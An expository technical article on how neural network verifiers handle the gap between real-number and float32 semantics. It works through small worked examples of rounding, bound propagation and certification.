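# Real-number and floating-point semantics as the target of neural network verification

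## What a verifier proves and how a network computes its output

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of hardware and software. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only individual inputs. The usual example is proving that no sufficiently small change to a given picture alters the label an image classifier assigns it. Researchers have compared their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, name autonomous systems, robotics and cybersecurity among the areas where such guarantees are essential.

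A verifier proves properties of a mathematical function, which most of the literature defines over the real numbers, with unlimited precision. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it has to round most results. The two outputs usually differ slightly, and occasionally the difference makes a proved property false of the network that runs.

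### The network, its scores and the margin

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. The input might be the 784 pixel intensities of a 28 × 28 picture of a handwritten digit, as in MNIST, a standard dataset for experiments. Each layer has a matrix of weights W and a list of biases b, both of which training has settled. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes the computation for layers k = 1, …, L as

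z₀ = x,  aₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  zₖ = φₖ(aₖ).

Each entry of aₖ belongs to one neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a bias. The activation function φ then acts on each entry separately. In verification research it is most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer commonly has no ReLU. A neuron in the first layer of a fully connected MNIST network adds 784 products, one for each pixel of the image. The formula doesn't specify the order of addition, which makes no difference over the real numbers.

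The final layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class, so a network with ten classes has nine margins at each input.

Here is a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes A and B, and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  score of A = 3h₁,  score of B = h₂.

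On the input (3, 1), the hidden values are 2 and 4, and the scores are 6 and 4, so the network predicts A with a margin of 2.

### Local robustness

The property that verifiers most often address is local robustness. Fix an input x and a radius ε. The network is robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

The bars stand for a distance, and authors choose different ones. Murray uses Euclidean distance. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an example in which each pixel of a greyscale image, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by at most 0.1. The distance in that example is the largest change in any one pixel.

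Robustness is easier to handle as a condition on margins. If the network predicts class i at x, its margin over another class is the score of i minus the score of that class, and every such margin must stay above zero throughout the region. Murray uses this strict condition, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that no margin fall below zero, so a tie counts as safe. Exact ties are rare over the reals, but rounding makes them more likely because it can turn a slightly negative margin into zero.

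Robustness is one kind of property that pairs a precondition on the input with a postcondition on the output. The same tools apply to other properties of this form, such as "if there is an obstacle on the right, the output is not *turn right*" for a robot's controller.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

In VNN-COMP, a verifier has a limited time to check a network against a property. The network comes in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the property in VNN-LIB, a language for specifications. The property file describes a counterexample, which is an input in the specified region whose output breaks the requirement. The verifier proves the property by showing that no such input exists and refutes it by finding one. It answers true, false with a counterexample, or unknown if it runs out of time or gives up. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct proof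 or counterexample, give nothing for an unknown, and deduct 150 points for a wrong answer.

A verifier can return each of these answers for the small network above. With ε = 0.1 in each coordinate around (3, 1), the first input lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval bound propagation, a simple method, computes with these ranges instead of single values at each layer. It finds that h₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and h₂ between 3.8 and 4.2, so the score of A is at least 5.4 and the score of B at most 4.2. These few arithmetic operations prove that none of the infinitely many inputs in the square can change the prediction.

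When the region is widened to ε = 0.3, the same method finds that A scores at least 4.2 and B at most 4.6. These ranges overlap, so the method returns "unknown", even though the property is true. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout this square, so the margin equals 2x₁ − 4x₂, which has a minimum of 0.2 at the corner (2.7, 1.3). Interval propagation misses this because it bounds the two scores separately, ignoring their dependence on the same inputs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual remedy, branch and bound, which recursively splits a problem into easier pieces. At ε = 0.4 the property fails because the input (2.6, 1.4) is a counterexample, giving A a score of 3.6 and B a score of 4.0.

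Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property is true whenever the verifier answers "true", and complete if the verifier answers "true" whenever the property is true. For safety, soundness is the one that matters. Interval propagation is sound but, as the case of ε = 0.3 shows, incomplete. Either soundness or completeness is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, at least when the search runs the network in the form that its users will run.

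A certificate is a verifier's statement that a property holds for every input in a stated region. It is false if some input in the region violates the property when a computer executes the network. A sound verifier can still issue a false certificate, because soundness requires the property to be true of a particular function, and that function may not be the one the computer executes. How much the two functions can differ depends on the arithmetic.

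### Float32 and rounding

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that PyTorch and TensorFlow typically default to 32-bit floating point (float32), and that specialised chips may favour 16-bit or 8-bit formats. The IEEE 754 standard, which dates from 1985, sets the rules for float32. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) write in *Floating-point arithmetic* that before the standard, computers differed so much in base, precision and rounding that portable numerical software sometimes needed tricks such as multiplying by 1 in the right place.

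A float32 number has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Its value is normally

± 1.f × 2^e,

where f stands for the 23 fraction bits, read in binary, and e runs from −126 to 127. The leading 1 takes up no storage, so the format has 24 significant bits.

Because the number of significant bits is constant, the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger in magnitude. The gap is 2^-23, about 0.00000012, between 1 and 2, and twice that between 2 and 4. Between 2^23 and 2^24 the gap is 1, and above 2^24 (16,777,216) the format has no odd integers.

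Numbers below 2^-126 in magnitude have a leading 0 instead of a leading 1. These subnormal numbers are spaced 2^-149 apart down to zero and have fewer significant bits as they get smaller. The largest finite number is about 3.4 × 10^38, and an operation whose exact result lies too far beyond it overflows to plus or minus infinity. Adding infinity to minus infinity, or multiplying zero by infinity, gives NaN ("not a number"), and further arithmetic on a NaN gives NaN again. An overflow in an early layer can therefore make the class scores infinite or NaN.

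IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for the four basic operations and the square root, which means that the computer must return the same number as if it had rounded the exact result. The default rule, round-to-nearest, ties-to-even, picks the closest float32 number. When the exact result lies halfway between two neighbours, it picks the one whose last bit is 0.

This rule gives a simple bound on the error of a single operation. Suppose the exact result lies between 2^e and 2^(e+1). Its neighbours are 2^(e−23) apart, so the nearest one is at most half of that, 2^(e−24), away. The result itself is at least 2^e. Dividing the error by the result gives at most 2^-24. In the usual notation, with fl( ) for the computed value and op for any of the four basic operations,

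fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d),  |d| ≤ u = 2^-24.

The constant u is the unit roundoff, about 6 × 10^-8 for float32. Boldo and colleagues call the formula the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, and most analysis of rounding error is based on it.

Like the format, the model has limits at very small and very large numbers. The exact square of 2^-80 is 2^-160, which is far below the smallest subnormal number, so the computer returns 0, a relative error of 100 per cent. Murray's version of the formula therefore adds a second term for multiplication and division, an absolute error of at most 2^-150. Addition and subtraction don't need it, because when the exact sum of two float32 numbers is that small, it is always a float32 number itself. The model can't describe overflow at all, because no finite d turns a finite result into infinity. Anyone who uses the model must therefore first show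 that no overflow occurs.

### Why the order of additions matters

A relative error of six parts in a hundred million sounds harmless, and for a single operation it is. Sums are different. Take the three numbers 2^24, 1 and −2^24, whose exact sum is 1, and add them in float32 from left to right. The first step should give 16,777,217, an odd integer above 2^24, which the format lacks. It lies exactly halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The tie goes to the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 16,777,216, and the 1 has vanished:

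(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0,  but  (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lists the three ways to reduce three terms to one. The exact sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24 is 1. In single precision with default rounding, adding 2^24 and 1 first gives 2^24, so the total is 0. Adding 2^24 and −2^24 first gives a total of 1. Adding 1 and −2^24 first also gives 1, because the intermediate result, −16,777,215, is represented exactly.

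Every step in the failed sum obeys the standard model. The first addition has a relative error of 1 in about 16.8 million, just within the unit roundoff. The next step cancels the large number and leaves the error, which is as large as the true answer. Wider formats have the same problem at larger numbers. Szász and colleagues give a 64-bit example that uses 2^53 in place of 2^24.

A neuron's weighted sum is this kind of computation, with hundreds of terms instead of three. If a neuron adds the products 2^24, 1 and −2^24, its ReLU output is 1 in real arithmetic, but 0 or 1 in float32, depending on the order of addition. The person who trained the network seldom chooses that order. On a graphics processor, which adds many terms in parallel, the order often depends on the hardware.

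### Which function is the property about?

The formula for local robustness contains class(x′), the class that the network predicts at x′. The arithmetic above gives more than one way to compute this class, so it is unclear which function the property describes.

The choice between real-number and floating-point semantics is often left to convention. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT (2024)*, which presents a verifier that took third place in VNN-COMP 2026, defines the network's operations over the real numbers and states soundness with respect to them. Ladner and colleagues observe that many other verification algorithms assume real arithmetic implicitly. Yet the competition's organisers check each counterexample by running the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which computes in floating point, so a "true" and a "false" in the same results table can refer to different functions.

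Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, warned early that neglecting the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic makes verification unsound in a way an adversary can systematically exploit. Szász and colleagues go further and argue that the deployed network, including its hardware, software and order of operations, is a different mathematical object from the real-valued one, and that verification should target the deployed network. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, separates exact real arithmetic from explicit finite-precision arithmetic, so each theorem must be stated explicitly for one or the other.

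Neural network verification has four candidate targets. The real-number target is the function the network computes when its stored weights are evaluated with exact real arithmetic. The floating-point target is the function it computes when every operation is rounded to a floating-point format, such as float32, by the IEEE 754 rules. The fixed-order target is the floating-point function of one program, with its order of additions and every other numerical choice fixed. The any-order target is the set of all outputs the network can give when a computer may add the terms of its sums in any order.

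## The real-valued network as the target

The real-number target of a network with n inputs and m outputs is a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ that applies the stored weights without rounding. Every finite float32 number is an integer times a power of two, so each weight in the model file is an exact fraction. For example, a weight of 0.1 is stored as 13,421,773/2^27, about 0.1000000015, and f uses that fraction. A ReLU network only multiplies, adds and compares, so if the inputs are fractions, the outputs of f are too, and they can be computed exactly from the model file.

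The file therefore determines f, as long as everyone interprets its operations the same way. Matrix products and ReLUs leave little room for disagreement, but other operations are less clear because ONNX has no formal semantics. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports that the ONNX documentation described convolution in a single sentence, without a mathematical definition, and referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details of several operators. A verifier's developers have to supply the missing definitions themselves.

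### Why verification began here

Over the real numbers, a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU either passes its input on (active) or outputs zero (inactive). For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, every layer is a linear function plus a constant, so the whole network is too. The two-neuron network above has four patterns. The margin of A over B is 2x₁ − 4x₂ where both neurons are active, 3x₁ − 3x₂ where only the first is, −x₁ − x₂ where only the second is, and 0 where neither is. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k patterns, and flat boundaries separate the regions where they apply.

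Mathematicians had good tools for such functions long before neural network verification existed. Linear programming finds the minimum of a linear function over a region with flat sides, so it can settle a robustness question within one pattern. Mixed-integer programming handles all the patterns together by adding a variable d for each ReLU, which must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output z satisfies

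z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ u·d,  z ≤ a − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces z = a, and d = 0 forces z = 0. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which look for values that satisfy a logical combination of constraints, can treat each ReLU as an "or" between two linear cases. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the specification language, VNN-LIB, as a subset of the SMT language for linear arithmetic over the reals.

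According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, the first tools used SMT solvers, others used mixed-integer programming, and both approaches required a lot of computation. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Later tools turned to bound propagation and accepted a somewhat oversized set of outputs. The interval method above is the simplest form of bound propagation. All these methods rely on a sum being linear in its terms, but a rounded sum changes in tiny steps, jumping from one floating-point number to the next.

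### One neuron by linear bounds

Take a neuron with a = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 2 and z = ReLU(a), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The smallest value of a is −3, at (−1, 1), and the largest is 7, at (1, −1). Over that range the graph of the ReLU runs flat from −3 to 0 and then climbs to 7. A straight line between its two endpoints never passes below it, which gives an upper bound to go with two obvious lower ones:

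z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ 0.7(a + 3) = 0.7a + 2.1.

In terms of the inputs, the upper bound is z ≤ 1.4x₁ − 2.1x₂ + 3.5.

Suppose that the network's score is s = z + 2x₂, where the second term reaches the output through a connection that skips the neuron. Interval propagation adds the largest value of z, which is 7, to the largest value of 2x₂, which is 2, and concludes that s is at most 9. Linear bounds keep track of x₂ in both terms:

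s ≤ 1.4x₁ − 2.1x₂ + 3.5 + 2x₂ = 1.4x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 3.5 ≤ 5.

If the specification requires s to stay below 6, linear bounds can prove it but intervals can't. The bound of 5 is exact, since s = 5 at (1, −1). In larger networks the bound is rarely exact, because the gap between the line and the bent graph adds slack at every neuron. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound.

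### Two places where rounding enters

The calculation above used exact decimals, but a float32 verifier can't store 0.7 or 2.1 exactly. It stores the nearest float32 numbers, about 0.69999999 and 2.0999999, so at a = 7 the line reaches only about 6.9999998, below the neuron's true output of 7. Even if the verifier did everything else exactly, its upper bound on s would be 4.9999998. It could then "prove" that s is at most 4.9999999, which is false at (1, −1).

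The mistake in this example comes from the verifier's own arithmetic, since the network is never run, and it makes the verifier unsound even about f. Running the network introduces further rounding errors, which Murray treats as a separate problem that needs a separate remedy.

### Outward rounding

PyRAT accounts for its own rounding errors by always rounding in the most pessimistic direction. For an operation whose exact result is x, it computes two floating-point numbers, one no larger than x and one no smaller. IEEE 754 makes this practical because it defines rounding down and rounding up as well as rounding to nearest. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* describes the same scheme for their solver JET, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

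In float32, the number 0.7 becomes the interval from 11,744,051/2^24 to 11,744,052/2^24, which contains the true value. If the exact operands of an addition or multiplication lie inside their intervals, the exact result lies inside the computed interval too. Applying this to each operation in turn shows that the final interval contains f(x) for every x in the region. The upper bound on s in the example therefore cannot fall below 5.

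Controlling the direction of rounding makes the interval slightly wider and the analysis somewhat slower. PyRAT's sound mode, which does this, runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for a faster analysis. Tsao and Talbot attribute the CPU restriction to PyTorch, which PyRAT uses on GPUs and which offers no control over the direction of rounding.

Outward rounding guarantees that the interval contains f(x), but not that it contains the output of the running network. For the earlier neuron that adds 2^24, 1 and −2^24, a verifier working in float64, the 64-bit format, represents every intermediate result exactly and returns the interval [1, 1]. This is correct for f, but a float32 network that adds from left to right outputs 0.

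The same verifier working in float32 from left to right would first get the interval from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2, and then [0, 2], which contains both answers. Rounding to nearest always gives a result between those of rounding down and rounding up, so plain intervals cover the network's execution if the verifier repeats the network's operations in the same format and order. Verifiers seldom do this. Linear bounds collect and cancel terms, as with the two x₂ terms above, and cancelling 2^24 against −2^24 first gives [1, 1] again.

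### Exact rational arithmetic

Another remedy is to avoid floating point in the verifier altogether. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny compiles its real numbers to fractions of unlimited length.

Their method relies on a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that moving the input by a distance δ changes a margin by at most Lδ. If every margin at x exceeds its Lε, no input within ε of x can change the predicted class. To find L, the certifier bounds how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. A matrix stretches distances by at most a factor of its operator norm, and a ReLU never stretches them. L for a pair of classes is the product of the hidden layers' norms and the length of the difference between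 the two classes' rows in the last matrix.

For the two-neuron network, the hidden matrix stretches every vector by a factor of exactly √2. The rows of the last matrix are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference has length √10, so L = √2 · √10 = √20, about 4.47. The margin at (3, 1) is 2, so the method certifies any Euclidean radius below 2/√20, about 0.447. This is the best possible bound because both classes score 4.2 at (2.8, 1.4), which is exactly that far from (3, 1).

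Larger matrices need an iterative approximation of the operator norm. The common power method approaches the norm from below, which is unsafe, so Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the norm, and repeats this n times. The square root of the sum of the squared entries of the resulting matrix is never less than its norm, so taking n further square roots gives an upper bound on the norm of the original matrix. For the hidden matrix above, the bound starts at 2, drops to 1.68 after one step and 1.54 after two, and approaches √2 ≈ 1.41.

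The fractions would soon become too long to manage, so the program truncates each matrix to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the error from each truncation. Dafny checks the proof that the result is an upper bound, though the program assumes a few standard facts about matrices.

An earlier certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues, which used floating-point arithmetic, computed a Lipschitz bound of 0 for a toy network with two weights of about ±1.2 × 10^-38. It then certified every output at every radius, although the network's prediction changes at the input 0. The Dafny program returned a bound of about 7 × 10^-12, which is far above the true value of 2.4 × 10^-38 but safe.

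Tobler and colleagues needed 17 minutes to compute the bounds for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and then about 8 milliseconds per output. They certified 95.74 per cent of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, against 95.76 per cent for the unverified program. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the bounds took 19 hours. Murray later cut this to about 20 seconds, with almost identical norms, by running the matrix products in float64. The bounds are still sound for f because the computation accounts for rounding errors.

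The certifier's proof does not account for rounding in the network. The Dafny specification defines the network as a function f on real vectors, and its theorem covers an input v only if the output given to the certifier is exactly f(v). In Murray's experiments with this certifier, as in any practical use, the output came from a float32 run. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that the network will run in floating point and leave that gap to future research.

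### What tools mean by "sound"

The word "sound" can obscure this distinction. In the VNN-COMP 2025 report, PyRAT's developers write that their tool maintains "floating-point soundness". In their own paper, they describe the same precaution as soundness with respect to real arithmetic. The two descriptions are consistent, because the first refers to the arithmetic PyRAT computes in and the second refers to the real-valued network f that its conclusions are about.

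In JET, Tsao and Talbot similarly promise numerical soundness, define each layer as a function between spaces of real vectors, and call a result sound if it includes every real solution of the constraints. *TorchLean* is more explicit in using the real numbers as the reference for its theorem statements, and it proves, operation by operation, that its float32 intervals enclose the corresponding real values.

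Murray lists many leading tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV, as assuming real arithmetic both for the network and for their own computation. The entry for α,β-CROWN in the competition report mentions 32-bit or 64-bit floating point only as a hardware requirement. A proof from such a tool could be wrong about f, although the underlying algorithm is sound in theory. A few verifiers, such as DeepPoly, account for rounding in the network.

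*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the specification language that would make users state which kind of number a query is about, which the first version gave them no way to do. Users declare each input and output with a type such as float32, or declare all of them as "real". Declaring them as "real" explicitly permits the solver to treat the network as a real-valued function, and records that the user accepts a result that may not hold when the network runs. Roy and colleagues regard this reading as potentially unsound, but they kept it so that existing solvers could take part while the field moves towards floating-point verification.

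### The case for the real-number target

One attraction of f is that it does not depend on hardware. A proof about f does not involve a particular processor, library or order of additions, so two groups can check each other's work without owning the same machine. The objection is that these details determine which numbers the network produces, and they can differ between running systems.

For the same reason, the proof still holds when the network runs on a different machine. A company that moves its classifier from one graphics processor to another doesn't have to verify f again, but only because the proof never covered either machine, and the classifier's predictions can still change. Changing the weights does require a new proof. Converting a float32 model to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers replaces most of its weights with different fractions, which makes a different f.

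The real-valued network f is also far easier to analyse mathematically. Linear programming, linear bounds and Lipschitz constants all apply to f, whereas the rounded network is not piecewise linear in any useful sense. Murray points out that the rounded network is not Lipschitz either, because its output can jump by a whole rounding step between two almost identical inputs. This is the strongest of the four arguments, but it supports using f in a proof more than it supports proving results only about f. Murray's own certifier uses the Lipschitz constant of f and then adds a bound on how far the float32 outputs can differ from those of f. Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either verifying the actual program or verifying the idealised network and showing that the guarantee extends to the program.

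Rounding errors are tiny in ordinary models, but a proof about the real-valued network f doesn't establish this. When Murray tested three normally trained float32 networks at their standard radii, a search found no certified test image that rounding had made unsafe, so in practice a proof about f was good enough for those models. But by changing only the biases, Murray increased the rounding errors about a millionfold without affecting the Lipschitz constants, so a certifier that analyzes only f can't distinguish the altered network from the original. The format also matters, since the unit roundoff of float16 is 8,192 times that of float32. Someone therefore has to check that the errors are small for the model and format in question, which is the floating-point analysis that choosing f was supposed to avoid.

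### Inputs that no machine can represent

A claim about f is stronger than a claim about execution in that it covers every point in a region of ℝⁿ, including the infinitely many that float32 cannot represent, such as those with a coordinate of 1/3 or √2. Murray's floating-point guarantee covers only inputs that the format can represent, which are the only ones a deployed network can receive.

Whether a property holds can depend on whether the network is evaluated in real or floating-point arithmetic. For example, a network with one input, one weight of 1 and no ReLU outputs its input unchanged. The property that its output is less than 1/10 for every input from 0 to 1/10 is false over the reals, because the input 1/10 violates it. The property is true in float32, because the largest float32 number in that range is 13,421,772/2^27, about 0.099999994, and multiplying by 1 causes no rounding.

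A complete verifier for f would correctly report 1/10 as a counterexample, but nobody could reproduce the failure by running the network, because 1/10 rounds to 0.1000000015 in float32, which lies just outside the region. In 2025, VNN-COMP's organisers relied only on the outputs from ONNX Runtime and discarded any output values the tools supplied.

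## IEEE 754 execution as the target

Let F be the set of finite float32 numbers, and let F̄ be F together with +∞, −∞ and NaN. The floating-point target of a network with n inputs and m outputs is a function

f̂: Fⁿ → F̄ᵐ

with the same layers and the same stored weights as f, except that every operation rounds its result. Park and colleagues define a function, called rnd here, that rounds a real number to the nearest member of F, with the usual rule for ties. From 2^128 − 2^103 upwards, half a step beyond the largest finite number, it returns +∞, and it treats large negative numbers the same way. Rounded addition and multiplication are

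a ⊕ b = rnd(a + b),  a ⊗ b = rnd(a × b).

A neuron multiplies each input by its weight using ⊗, sums the products using ⊕ in some order, and adds the bias last. ReLU causes no further rounding. *TorchLean* obtains both functions from one graph of operations, since evaluating it over the real numbers gives f and evaluating it over float32 gives f̂.

Local robustness of f̂ is the condition that

for every x′ in Fⁿ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(f̂(x′)) = class(f̂(x)).

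This looks almost the same as the earlier formula, but the inputs, the distance and the class all behave differently.

### Inputs and distances

There are 1,065,353,217 float32 numbers from 0 to 1, counting +0 and −0 as one. More than 99 per cent of them are below one half, because float32 numbers are denser near zero. The region around an input is therefore a finite set of points, though the whole input space for a 784-pixel image has more than 10^7077 of them.

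A small enough region contains no float32 point other than x. If every coordinate of x lies between 0.5 and 1, the nearest float32 neighbours are at least 2^-25 away, about 3 × 10^-8. With ε = 10^-8, every network executed in float32 is therefore robust at x. The real-valued network f is not automatically robust there, because its region still contains infinitely many points.

Many systems can receive only some of the points in F. In one of the searches for false certificates, Murray allowed only images that a camera could have stored, with intensities k/255 for whole numbers k from 0 to 255. Apart from 0 and 1, none of these fractions is a float32 number, so a program has to round them before the network starts, and the result depends on how it computes them. For example, dividing 3 by 255 gives about 0.0117647061, whereas multiplying 3 by the rounded value of 1/255 gives about 0.0117647070,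 the next float32 number up.

The distance test also involves arithmetic. Suppose ε = 1, the distance is Euclidean, and x′ differs from x by 1 in one pixel and by 2^-13 in another. The true distance is √(1 + 2^-26), slightly more than 1, so x′ lies outside the region. In float32, 1 + 2^-26 rounds to 1, so the computed distance is 1 and x′ passes the test. The cleaner definition uses exact distances between representable points, because the region is part of the specification and the network never computes it. Murray likewise re-checked every reported counterexample in exact arithmetic. The radius needs the same care, because float32 stores 0.1 as a slightly larger number.

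### Ties, overflow and NaN

Suppose the exact score of class A is 1 + 2^-25 and that of class B is 1. The network predicts A in real arithmetic, but in float32 both scores are 1 and the prediction depends on how the program breaks ties. A common rule picks the class listed first, so reordering the labels can change whether the network is robust.

Overflow can happen even when the final answer is small enough to represent. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a vector with two entries of 10^20. Its Euclidean length is about 1.4 × 10^20, well within float32's range, but squaring each entry gives 10^40, which overflows, so PyTorch returns infinity. The same page warns that an operation on very large finite inputs may give a finite result on one processor and infinity or NaN on another.

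Two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, and verifiers usually assume this, but it fails for NaN. The current edition of the standard (IEEE, 2019) defines a fourth relation, "unordered", which holds whenever at least one of the values compared is NaN. NaN therefore isn't even equal to itself, and "A scores higher than B" and "B scores at least as high as A" are both false if either score is NaN.

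A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, which can affect the correct answer under IEEE 754. Suppose a network's scores are NaN on every input, and the file describes an input where B scores at least as high as A. That comparison is false for NaN, so no such input exists and the correct answer is "true". If the property instead required A to score higher than B on every input, the correct answer would be "false". Over the reals, the two formulations are equivalent.

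A ReLU can also hide a NaN. IEEE 754 recommends two maximum operations. `maximum` returns NaN if either argument is NaN, while `maximumNumber` returns the argument that is a number. If a is NaN, max(0, a) is therefore NaN with `maximum` but 0 with `maximumNumber`. Later layers then receive an ordinary zero, and the class scores may show no sign of the NaN.

### What the standard fixes

Even once these questions have answers, "the float32 execution of this network" does not name one function, because IEEE 754 mainly specifies individual operations, not the result of a whole program. It requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and fused multiply-add. Given the same operands and settings, each of these six operations produces the same number on every conforming machine and in every programming language.

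Fused multiply-add joined the standard in 2008. It computes a × b + c and rounds once, whereas a separate multiplication and addition round twice. NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026), a white paper for programmers of the company's graphics processors, works through the case

a = b = 1 + 2^-23,  c = −(1 + 2^-22).

The exact product is 1 + 2^-22 + 2^-46. With separate operations, the product rounds to 1 + 2^-22, and adding c gives 0. The fused operation keeps the last term and returns the exact answer, 2^-46. Both results conform to the standard. If a is a neuron's input, b its weight and c its bias, the property "this neuron is active" holds only with the fused operation.

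The fused operation is usually more accurate, but its result isn't always closer to f. Consider a neuron whose two inputs both equal 1 + 2^-23, with weights −(1 + 2^-23) and 1 + 2^-23. The products cancel exactly, so f gives 0. Separate operations also give 0, because both products round to the same magnitude. A program that uses fused operations rounds the first product to store it, then adds the unrounded second product and gets 2^-46.

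### What it leaves open

Writing a*b + c doesn't necessarily determine which of these two computations runs. A compiler can replace the separate multiplication and addition with a fused operation without being asked, which is called contraction. IEEE recommends that programming languages preserve the written sequence of operations when no optimisation is enabled, and that they let programmers allow or forbid contraction, but practice varies. According to NVIDIA, its compiler merges multiplications and additions by default. Programmers can turn this off with a compiler flag or write the operations in a special form that the compiler never merges.

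The standard also lets the programming language choose the format of intermediate results within an expression. The earlier sum (2^24 + 1) − 2^24, which is 0 in float32, is 1 if the computer holds the first result in a wider format. IEEE 754 forbids a program from using the wider value after assigning it to a float32 variable. Results were hard to predict on older Intel-style processors because their x87 instructions often computed with 80 bits. As NVIDIA describes, the result could depend on whether the compiler kept an intermediate value in the processor or wrote it to memory, which rounded it.

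For neural networks, the largest gap in IEEE 754 is that it doesn't define a unique result for sums over vectors. Its recommended operations include the sum of a vector and the dot product of two vectors, which a neuron computes before adding its bias. An implementation may add the terms in any order and in any wider format, and the result is only "an implementation-defined approximation". The standard's conditions for reproducible results leave out these operations. Two libraries can therefore both follow the standard and compute different matrix products from the same inputs.

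PyTorch doesn't guarantee bitwise identical results across releases, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. It also doesn't guarantee that a matrix product computed alone will match, bit for bit, the same product computed as part of a batch, so the number of images a classifier processes together can affect its scores.

### Modes that leave IEEE arithmetic

The choices so far use only the standard's operations, but some hardware modes replace those operations while the program still declares its numbers as float32.

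TensorFloat-32 (TF32) is a mode for matrix products and convolutions on NVIDIA graphics processors from the Ampere generation onwards. The hardware uses only the first 10 of the 23 fraction bits of each float32 input. For example, multiplying 1 + 2^-11 by 1 gives 1. An input can lose almost one part in 1,024 of its value, which is more than 16,000 times the unit roundoff of float32.

By default, PyTorch enables TF32 for convolutions and disables it for other matrix products. On a processor that supports TF32, a float32 image classifier with convolutional and fully connected layers therefore runs in two different arithmetics unless the user changes the setting. PyTorch has a separate switch for each kind of operation, and setting a switch to "ieee" restores full float32 arithmetic for that operation.

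Even TF32 arithmetic can give different results on different processors. According to PyTorch's documentation, AMD's MI300 processors round down when accumulating sums, which biases results slightly towards negative numbers. NVIDIA's version rounds to nearest and has between a third and a half as much error. Programs usually add 16-bit products in float32, but some graphics processors can reduce intermediate sums to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch permits this by default for bfloat16.

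The matrix units in these processors may also add several numbers at once, and the rounded sum can then fall when one of the terms grows, which never happens in IEEE addition. Mikaitis, in *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders*, proves that this can happen in units that add four or more terms without normalising the intermediate results. Suppose a unit aligns all four terms with the largest one, keeps 24 bits and drops the rest. It adds 1 − 2^-24 and three copies of 2^-24 correctly and gets 1 + 2^-23. If the first term grows to 1, the last bit the unit keeps is worth 2^-23, so all three small terms are dropped and the sum falls to 1.

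*Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, which examined the matrix units of NVIDIA's V100, T4 and A100 processors, also identifies non-monotonicity in adders of the same type. With IEEE addition, a verifier can bound a sum by running the network's own additions on the smallest and largest value of each term. This method can fail with a non-monotonic adder, because a value between those extremes can produce a sum outside the bounds.

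### Flushing subnormal numbers to zero

IEEE 754 keeps subnormal numbers by default, which is called gradual underflow. Many processors can replace them with zero instead, which is often faster. The standard includes this as an optional setting called abruptUnderflow. NVIDIA's compiler keeps subnormals by default but replaces them with zero in a fast mode, in which single-precision divisions and square roots are also no longer correctly rounded.

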